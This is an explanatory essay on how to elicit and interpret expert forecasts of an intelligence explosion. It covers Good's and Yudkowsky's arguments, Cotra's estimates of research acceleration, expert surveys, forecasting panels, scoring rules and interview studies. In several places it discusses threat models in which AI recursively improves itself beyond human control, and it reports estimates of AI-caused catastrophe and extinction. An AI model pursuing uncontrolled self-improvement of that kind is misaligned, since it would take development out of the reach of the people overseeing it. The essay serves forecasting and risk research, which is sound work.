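# Drawing Out Expert Reasoning About an Intelligence Explosion When No Probability Is Agreed

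## What an intelligence explosion is, and why experts have no agreed probability for it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems develop more capable AI systems, each round faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. Some experts regard it as remote, or as a mistaken idea, while others now expect it in 2027. No one has observed one, so a company or government that wants to know how likely it is has no past cases to count and must ask experts. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting their judgements, together with the reasons for them and the uncertainty around them.

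### Good's argument and the question of returns

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

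The deduction implies that machines would improve, but not by how much or how easily. A machine might need enormous resources to improve its own design slightly, and no further improvement might be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore recasts Good's thesis as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. When a system uses its thinking to get better at thinking (through more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms), how much extra thinking does it gain, and does the return hold up when the system reinvests that gain?

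He illustrated the possible answers with a nuclear pile, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. A pile's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases by splitting atoms. If k is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to another half unit, then a quarter, and the total levels off at two units. If k is above 1, each generation is larger than the one before.

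Yudkowsky calls the first case a fizzle. The argument for it is that many search spaces in computer science are exponentially large and the easiest improvements are found first, so returns grow only as the logarithm of effort. A system that puts in a million units of work would get back 6 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms). If it adds those 6 to its effort, the next return is about 6.000003. In his middle case, combustion, k is slightly above 1, as it roughly has been for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually because no single system contributes much compared with billions of people. He attributes something like this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

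For the explosion case he points out that people have never been able to reinvest the fruits of agriculture or science in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He also argues from evolution: it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is hard to square with returns that shrink logarithmically. (He calls his own version of this argument incredibly oversimplified.)

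The value of k alone does not determine how fast a chain reaction grows. In the first man-made chain reaction, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons comes out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the neutrons released immediately, without counting the late ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time between making an improvement and benefiting from it, which is long if the next step needs a new chip factory and short if it needs only new software. People who agree that returns exceed 1 can therefore still disagree about takeoff speed, the time between AI with roughly human-level research ability and AI far beyond it.

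In this loop, AI systems at an AI company would take over part of the research, such as writing code and running experiments. Researchers would then get more done, so the next model would arrive sooner and take over a larger part. But new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and testing an idea takes computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster.

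Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives rough numbers for these drags in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats AI capability as the product of the computing power used for training and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms that make the same computing power go further. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers must grow perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of their product (a Cobb-Douglas function). If experiment compute stays the same, labour must then increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess for the necessary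 speed-up of labour to about ten times, a figure she calls very uncertain.

So doubling overall progress already requires an enormous gain in research labour, and experts disagree about whether each new generation of AI adds more labour than the next improvement requires. If it does, the gains exceed whatever slows progress, and the loop of AI improving AI accelerates. Cotra thinks the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

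The futurist Ramez Naam gave a sceptic's answer in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). As Noah Smith summarises it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam argued that each gain in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the one before, that acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money, that AI could so far automate only short stretches of research, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from a model that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. METR's November report, as Cotra reads it, puts progress at the AI company Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate, which weakens the claim about pace that Naam made in September 2026. Diminishing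 returns are a separate question, and Cotra's own calculation includes them.

Experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen at all. According to a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on reactions to METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that the explosion seems set to happen in 2027. Other researchers, such as François Chollet, argue that basic constraints or diminishing returns rule out a rapid escape beyond human control. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found agreement that recursive self-improvement, meaning any process in which AI improves AI, is possible. Such a process can stay feeble indefinitely and never become an explosion. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers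 at leading companies.

### One name, several events

Part of this spread comes from the wording. Suppose two economists, Anna and Ben, hold the same beliefs about the years up to 2035. Both give a 70% chance that AI progress runs at twice its former pace for a year, a 40% chance that AI does all the research at some leading company without people, and a 10% chance that a single year brings ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. A survey then asks each of them how likely "an intelligence explosion" is. Anna takes the term to mean the doubled pace and writes 70%, while Ben takes it to mean ten years' progress in one year and writes 10%. Arguments about chips or algorithms won't bring their answers closer, because they already agree about both. The reverse also happens and is harder to notice, when two people both write 30% but mean different things by it.

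Published accounts describe different outcomes. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition close to the one at the head of this section, with "exponential growth in AI capabilities" as the result. That wording is loose, because growth would be faster than exponential if each doubling took less time than the last. If the first doubling of capability took 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5 and so on, the total would never exceed 36 months, and the mathematics would make capability infinite at that point. (Yudkowsky works through this case for computer chips and does not believe the literal result.) MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus more on what happens outside the AI companies, and describe a century of technological progress in just a few years. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company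 would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on its best human team working without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, dates superintelligence to 2030.

These events need not happen together or in a fixed order. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Someone could expect that acceleration while doubting that full automation will follow. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together (AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after that) and notes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. An expert may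 accept the direction of all three claims but reject their speed, which a yes-or-no question can't record.

Even "progress doubles in speed", which looks like the most measurable of the candidates, needs a baseline, a measure and a cause. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, compares present progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and requires that AI automation be a plausible cause of the difference. A forecaster who used last year as the baseline would be forecasting a different event. The choice of measure also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it covers. It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold has already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records only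 a judgement that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, although the reviewers had a written threshold and confidential data.

### Why the usual anchors fail

Even when careful wording makes clear what experts are forecasting, they have no past intelligence explosions to start from. An insurer pricing a fire policy starts with how often similar houses burn, then adjusts. A forecaster who wants a base rate for an intelligence explosion has to take one from supposedly similar events, and forecasters choose different kinds of events.

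Hanson, in posts that Yudkowsky quotes, compared an intelligence explosion to the great changes in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He inferred that another change is perhaps overdue and that the economy would then double every week to month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. A participant in an online discussion put the idea among "beliefs in coming of a new world", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky calls this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis".

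Yudkowsky objects that the outside view (estimating from similar past cases and ignoring the details of this one) has worked for things like Christmas shopping, where this year closely resembles last year, but should do worse when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Hanson replies that people always find reasons why their case is the exception, and that anyone can invent a new theory about matters too remote to check. Both have a point. Four transitions in 600 million years are little evidence for estimating a rate, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. An interviewer cannot tell experts which base rate is correct, but can record which one each expert used.

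Forecasters of an intelligence explosion also get too little feedback to correct their estimates. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and has hundreds of results within a year or two. According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Nobody could confirm that this forecast was wrong until the century ended, 35 years after he made it.

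Much of the relevant evidence is held inside a few companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the leading laboratories, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the released models alone, one could claim that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make this claim untenable. An expert with access and an expert without it may therefore reason equally well and reach very different conclusions. Access does not end the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible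 interpretations, and a workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, had already found that data may not settle the dispute.

A forecast can also affect whether the event it predicts happens. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but in the same text they call for a slowdown. If governments believe them and act, 2027 will pass without one and the forecast will look wrong. A forecast can also help to fulfil itself. Yudkowsky suggests that the chipmaker Intel may have set its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's Law. The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, such as the probability of an explosion by 2030 if no government restricts training. This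 separates the expert's view of the technology from their view of politics, but the forecast can't be scored if the condition isn't met.

### What a probability means here, and how to score one

Without frequencies, "5%" can only be a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something. It can be read as betting odds, so a person who says 5% would be willing to stake $1 to win $19. Good was an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, which starts with a personal belief of this kind and revises it as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave a small positive probability to the existence of God so that evidence could in principle change his mind. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, so an expert who answers 0% to a question about an intelligence explosion has, taken literally, ruled out being persuaded by any future evidence.

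A personal probability can still be criticized. If someone makes many forecasts, we can collect all those given at 5% and see whether about one in twenty came true. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Calibration alone is not enough, because a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Scores therefore usually also reward forecasters for telling cases apart.

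The most common scoring rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives a 5% probability of an intelligence explosion by a deadline scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if there is no explosion by then and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if there is one.

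The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose the expert believes 5%. If she says 5%, her expected score is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. It rises to 0.05 if she rounds down to 0% to look sensible, and to 0.07 if she says 20% to raise the alarm. In general, someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p.

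Scoring forecasters this way works over many questions, but an intelligence explosion is a single question. Suppose the first expert gives a 5% chance of an explosion by some deadline, a second gives 30%, and an onlooker thinks them equally credible. If the deadline passes without an explosion, the onlooker should favour the first expert by only 58 to 42, which is almost no evidence after years of waiting. If the explosion does come, the onlooker should favour the second by six to one. That is real evidence, but 5% events sometimes happen, and the first expert may simply have been unlucky. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that AI progress sped up in a way to which Kokotajlo had given about 4%. Kokotajlo's Brier score on that item would be 0.92, close to the worst possible, yet a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score on one in 25 forecasts made at 4%.

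Asking an expert more questions is a slow way to check her probabilities. If she gives each of twenty independent events a 5% chance, the probability that none occurs is 36% if she is right, and still 12% if the true chance is 10%. Her record on other subjects is evidence about her habits, such as whether she is generally overconfident, but relying on it for an event without precedent assumes that good habits carry over.

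### Numbers and reasons

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a problem do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The intelligence explosion meets all three conditions, since experts dispute the returns that drive it, the odds, and how far to welcome it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons and new autocracies among the consequences, along with large improvements in the quality of life. People can still state probabilities under deep uncertainty, but the figure depends heavily on a choice of model that readers cannot tell from the figure itself.

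It therefore matters why someone is asking experts. A number helps anyone who has to compare this risk with others or decide how much to spend on it. It also commits the expert to a definite claim. A forecast of 60% would have been easier to score than Good's "unquestionably" or "more probable than not". Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect such numbers, and they can reach hundreds of people because each answer takes little time.

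Knowing an expert's reasons helps us tell which evidence should change their estimate, which we can't tell from the probability alone. Suppose two experts both say 5%, one because she thinks ideas in AI research are getting harder to find too quickly for an explosion, the other because he expects governments to step in. Evidence that ideas are not getting harder to find should change her estimate a good deal and his hardly at all, while the collapse of a treaty on AI should change his much more than hers. Interviews, scenarios and the joint search for cruxes (questions whose answers would move two disagreeing people towards each other) can draw out these reasons, but they are slower and involve fewer people than collecting probabilities, and they often end without a probability. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a method of this kind, in which each side would write down its curve for the returns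 on cognitive investment and say which curves it thinks history has ruled out. He thought the date of an explosion was probably unknowable, but that some of these smaller questions could be answered.

One forecast can also serve both aims. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and attributed the change to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a reader who distrusts it knows which part of Lifland's forecast to discount and what his earlier date was.

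## Surveys and forecasting panels that ask for a number

The quickest way to find out what many experts believe is to send them the same questionnaire and ask for a date or a probability. Forecasting panels collect the same kind of answer, but their organisers recruit a fixed group, question it repeatedly, and later check some of the answers against events. Most published odds on superintelligence or extinction come from surveys and panels. A few of their questions come close to asking about an intelligence explosion.

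### A few minutes or a few months

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in an online form. In their letter to the most-cited researchers, they promised that it would take only a few minutes (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The form had four questions about AI and three about the respondent, which leaves perhaps half a minute for each. People answered alone and never saw each other's answers.

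AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, does this on a larger scale. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the current edition of its survey, published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024, so they predate the speed-up at Anthropic that METR later estimated.

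Each edition of the AI Impacts survey goes to a new list of authors, so when the median moves, some researchers may have changed their minds, or AI Impacts may have reached different researchers. In 2023, for instance, it drew authors from six publication venues instead of two, according to its methods *FAQ*. But it has kept its wording almost constant since 2016. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed many of the questions, and AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of that team's data is hard to compare with its own.

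The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, keeps a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer new questions every month, so the institute can see whether each member's views have changed. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments). *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes the aim as collecting specific, measurable predictions and then tracking their accuracy.

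Forecasters who expect to be scored have more reason to look things up than survey respondents, who lose nothing by guessing. But scoring only helps with questions that resolve soon, because nobody can reward a forecaster this year for being right about 2100.

### Müller and Bostrom's two-year and thirty-year question

Müller and Bostrom asked about takeoff speed in the form of a conditional forecast. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then gave the probability that within 2 years, and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (That is the wording in the body of the paper. The form itself had "any human".)

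The 170 replies amounted to 31% of the people invited. The median was 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years, but the four groups that the two philosophers approached gave quite different answers:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
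| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is largely due to the second group, which supplied 42% of the replies. Its members had attended conferences for people who want to build general AI, and they were the most willing to answer. The other three groups had medians between 50% and 60%.

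Individuals differed even more than groups did. For the 30-year question, the mean was 62% and the standard deviation was 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly between 0 and 100 would have had a standard deviation of about 29. The actual answers must therefore have clustered towards both ends of the scale, so very few people gave an answer near the median of 75%. For the 2-year question, the mean was 19%, nearly twice the median, because a minority thought a very fast takeoff quite likely.

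Neither question specifies how the superior machines would come about. A respondent could expect them within 30 years because thousands of human researchers keep working, without any feedback loop. The 2-year figure is better evidence about an explosion, since ordinary research would struggle to make the same advance that quickly. But it still depends on the size of the gap between the two levels of machine ability, and "most professions" and "a typical human" are both vague. Müller and Bostrom concede that they should have said what they meant by "most".

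### Whether the explosion argument is right

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked part of its survey sample about the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, using a version of Good's argument. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five probability bands, each 20 percentage points wide.

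AI Impacts reported that the median answer in its 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, was an "about even chance". *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) put the same question to a random subset of its 2,778 respondents. Slightly more than half of that subset chose the even band or a higher one, and fewer than a third called the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely. Close to half put it below even, so the median should not be read as a view that most researchers share.

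The answers don't amount to a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the argument begins with an "if", concludes only that something "could" happen, and gives no date. Suppose a researcher thinks the argument is 50% likely to be right and gives a 40% chance that AI will do nearly all research by 2050. Her probability of an explosion started in this way by 2050 is then at most 20%, and it is lower if she thinks a loop that could run away might not.

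A companion question assumes that HLMI exists and asks for the probability that global technological improvement then speeds up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer in 2016 was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The thirty-year figure was again 80% in 2022, when respondents also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. These figures aren't directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's, because AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the two-year and thirty-year periods start much later. Portfolio reports newer figures from the current edition for dates and for catastrophic outcomes, but none for these two questions.

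METR has asked experts and superforecasters about something easier to measure, the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, as in Cotra's calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the respondents gave an 8–20% chance that this rate would triple by 2029. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, tripling the rate on a logarithmic scale means growing a thousandfold a year, or making three years' progress in one. That lies between Anna's doubled pace and Ben's ten years in one in the earlier example. The rate could also triple because companies bought far more chips, without any AI doing research.

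### What the forecasting panels have found

LEAP's experts disagree at least as much as the survey respondents do. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Their typical view of the near future is fairly restrained. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, against the public's 10%, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population.

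One LEAP result shows how easily a panel's number can be misdescribed. The institute described scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the fastest one, "rapid", best matched events. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a probability. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025, after a critic objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

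Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer of 23%. One may think there is a 23% chance that the rapid scenario arrives so clearly that every panelist agrees it has, and a 77% chance that no panelist thinks it has. Another may be certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will see it as rapid. Asking experts to predict the panel's verdict settles who will judge a vague outcome, but it mixes their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about their colleagues.

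The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people far more time and a reason to argue. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or on other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They first made forecasts alone, then conferred in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged these teams so that the two groups had to answer each other's arguments. Finally, participants read another team's forecasts and reasoning and could revise their answers again. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. On questions that no one will be able to settle for decades, they rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

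IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the AI experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%.

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. The tournament left a large written record of each side's reasons, and it weakened the explanation that the groups disagreed only because they had never heard each other's arguments. It could not show which group was right about extinction by 2100. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions that have since resolved. Extinction is also a different event from an intelligence explosion, which people might survive.

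### All tasks, all occupations, and two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts' results show how much wording matters. In the current edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but their 50% date for the full automation of all occupations was 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, it is hard to see which job would still not be automatable 56 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply.

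The gap between the two versions of the question shrank from 104 years in 2022 (2060 against 2164) to 69 years in 2023 (2047 against 2116). Before answering, people given the version about occupations estimate dates for several particular jobs, which may make them think of surgeons or priests, while the other group thinks of an abstract machine. Slow adoption doesn't obviously explain the gap, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will do. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

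Even specialists mix up which definition goes with which date. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 69-year gap, it pairs AI Impacts' 2047 date, which is for machines that can do every task, with Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires only that machines do most professions at least as well as a typical human. A reader would conclude that researchers expect this much easier milestone in 2047.

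Forecast dates also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years in which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives the others fixed years and asks for the probabilities. Both forms should produce the same curve, but people who receive fixed years tend to imply later dates. Respondents are assigned to a form at random, so differences in their opinions can't explain this.

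To turn the answers into one date, the analyst has to make further choices. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% probability for ten years from now, 15% for twenty and 35% for forty, but names no year for 50%. The analyst fits a smooth curve through her three points and reads the 50% year off it, so that year depends partly on the curve's shape. The analyst must then pick a rule for averaging the different respondents' curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps require judgement. A headline date such as 2042 therefore depends partly on the analyst's decisions.

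### Who answers

With 1,580 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. That margin assumes that the people who replied are like those who did not, and nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If 30% of respondents thought an explosion likely but only 15% of nonrespondents did, the true share would be 16.5%. More replies from the kind of people who already respond would not correct the error.

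A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the summary of the 2023 edition by AI Impacts' lead researcher, objected that the response rate was 15% and that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had compared the groups it could identify and found that most replied at similar rates. That comparison is useful, but it relies on traits such as career stage, so it can't rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who share those traits.

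Müller and Bostrom worried that their survey was missing people like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check, they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered did not lean towards later dates overall, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and these were the most persuadable of the non-respondents. The table above is better evidence that willingness to reply is related to opinion, since the group that replied most readily also gave the highest probabilities.

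Some of the bias runs the other way. The current AI Impacts edition says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from. These researchers have inside evidence, and Field and colleagues found them less sceptical of explosive growth.

People who come to a talk about AI risk are an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one such event at Harvard, where the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Not all of this difference comes from the choice of audience. The organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered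 ranges to tick instead of a blank for a number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

### Small chances and round numbers

Experts asked for a percentage mostly give round ones. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any whole percentage, yet all eight group medians in the table are multiples of five. Rounding 58% to 60% does little harm, but rounding matters much more near zero. On that form, a person who believed the chance of a takeoff within two years was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0%, which denies the possibility, or 1%, which overstates it tenfold.

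Bunching at round numbers also makes medians jump. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of AI Impacts' survey, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. A doubled median therefore need not mean that the typical researcher is twice as worried.

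An answer of 50% is hard to interpret because people also use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Someone who has thought hard about returns to AI research and someone who has never considered them can both write 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of response format in an experiment with members of the public, run as part of its work on the tournament. People who answered in percentages gave a median of a few per cent for human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning, gave medians of around one in tens of millions.

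Changing the form moved the answer by a factor of more than 100,000, far more than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The examples changed along with the format, and a list of very unlikely events may itself have lowered the answers, so we can't conclude that percentages inflate small risks and that odds reveal what people believe. The experiment does show that many people have no settled figure in mind for such an event and build one from whatever the form provides. Professional forecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so we shouldn't assume that their answers vary as widely. Still, anyone asking experts about an intelligence explosion by a near date should try both formats and compare the answers, because some experts will want to answer 1 in 10,000.

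### A quarter say that it already exists

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 and asked when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said it already is. Another 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 2.9% never.

The poll is a weak measure of what AI researchers think. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could count as a researcher, even if the paper was an unreviewed preprint. Playtech gives no response rate. Nothing suggests that the 103 respondents were a random sample, and even if they were, the 26.2% figure (27 people) would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points.

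Even with a larger and better sample, the question would still have been ambiguous. Playtech describes recursive self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with reduced human intervention. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, reporting the same poll, has "minimal" intervention. "Reduced" and "minimal" set very different thresholds, and "contributing" is vaguer still.

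The poll's 26% is far too low if any contribution from AI counts and surprisingly high if the system must do the whole job, so it probably measures how respondents divided between the two meanings. Under the loose meaning, nearly everyone should have said yes. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading laboratories have said publicly that AI generates most of their new code. The same researchers know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, so nearly everyone should have said no under the strict meaning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet".

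Another answer in the poll supports this reading. Only 5.9% of respondents, about six people, said that artificial superintelligence already exists. So at least 21 of the 27 who saw recursive self-improvement today must believe that it has not yet produced anything far beyond human experts, and they did not mean a completed intelligence explosion. An interviewer could have asked each of them what they meant.

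## Interviews and workshops that ask experts for their reasons

Field and colleagues conducted semi-structured interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers. They asked everyone the same 14 open-ended core questions about what automated AI research would look like, how companies would handle it and what could go wrong, and followed up on the answers. They often also asked what evidence would change the participant's mind.

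The interviewer gave participants a fixed definition of each main term when it first came up. This should prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anna and Ben, but only if the wording stays the same. The paper prints both the definition that mentions exponential growth and one that ends in explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Someone could easily expect the first kind of growth and doubt the second.

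### From transcripts to counts

After the interviews, the researchers transcribe the recordings, remove names and look for reasons that recur. They tag each passage that gives such a reason with a short label called a code. If one participant says that her team already waits weeks for chips, and another says that even a brilliant idea needs a long test run, both passages could get the code "computing power as a limit". In the 2025 study, the first author developed the codes inductively, taking them from the transcripts instead of starting with a list. He then grouped related codes into themes and counted the transcripts in which each code appeared. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 transcripts, and a shortage of data in five.

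When he wanted to sort participants by their views on a question, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He gave Claude each transcript in a separate session and asked it to pull out relevant quotations, assign the participant to a category such as "expects internal deployment" or "no clear position", and note whether the participant had stated the view or only implied it.

### What 25 researchers expected, and why

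Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest further candidates. Seven worked at a leading AI company and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

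Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that automation would make every other danger arrive faster. In 17, participants worried that AI would change faster than institutions could understand or control it. Only six worried that power would concentrate in whoever automates research first, although the paper's abstract lists this among the most frequent concerns.

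Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked the risk among the worst and 16 doubted, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. At least 11 therefore did both, so the 20 should not be counted as people who expect an intelligence explosion. The study's definition of automated AI research also covers much milder cases, because it includes any system that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". The interviewers chose this loose wording to avoid pushing participants towards one picture of the future.

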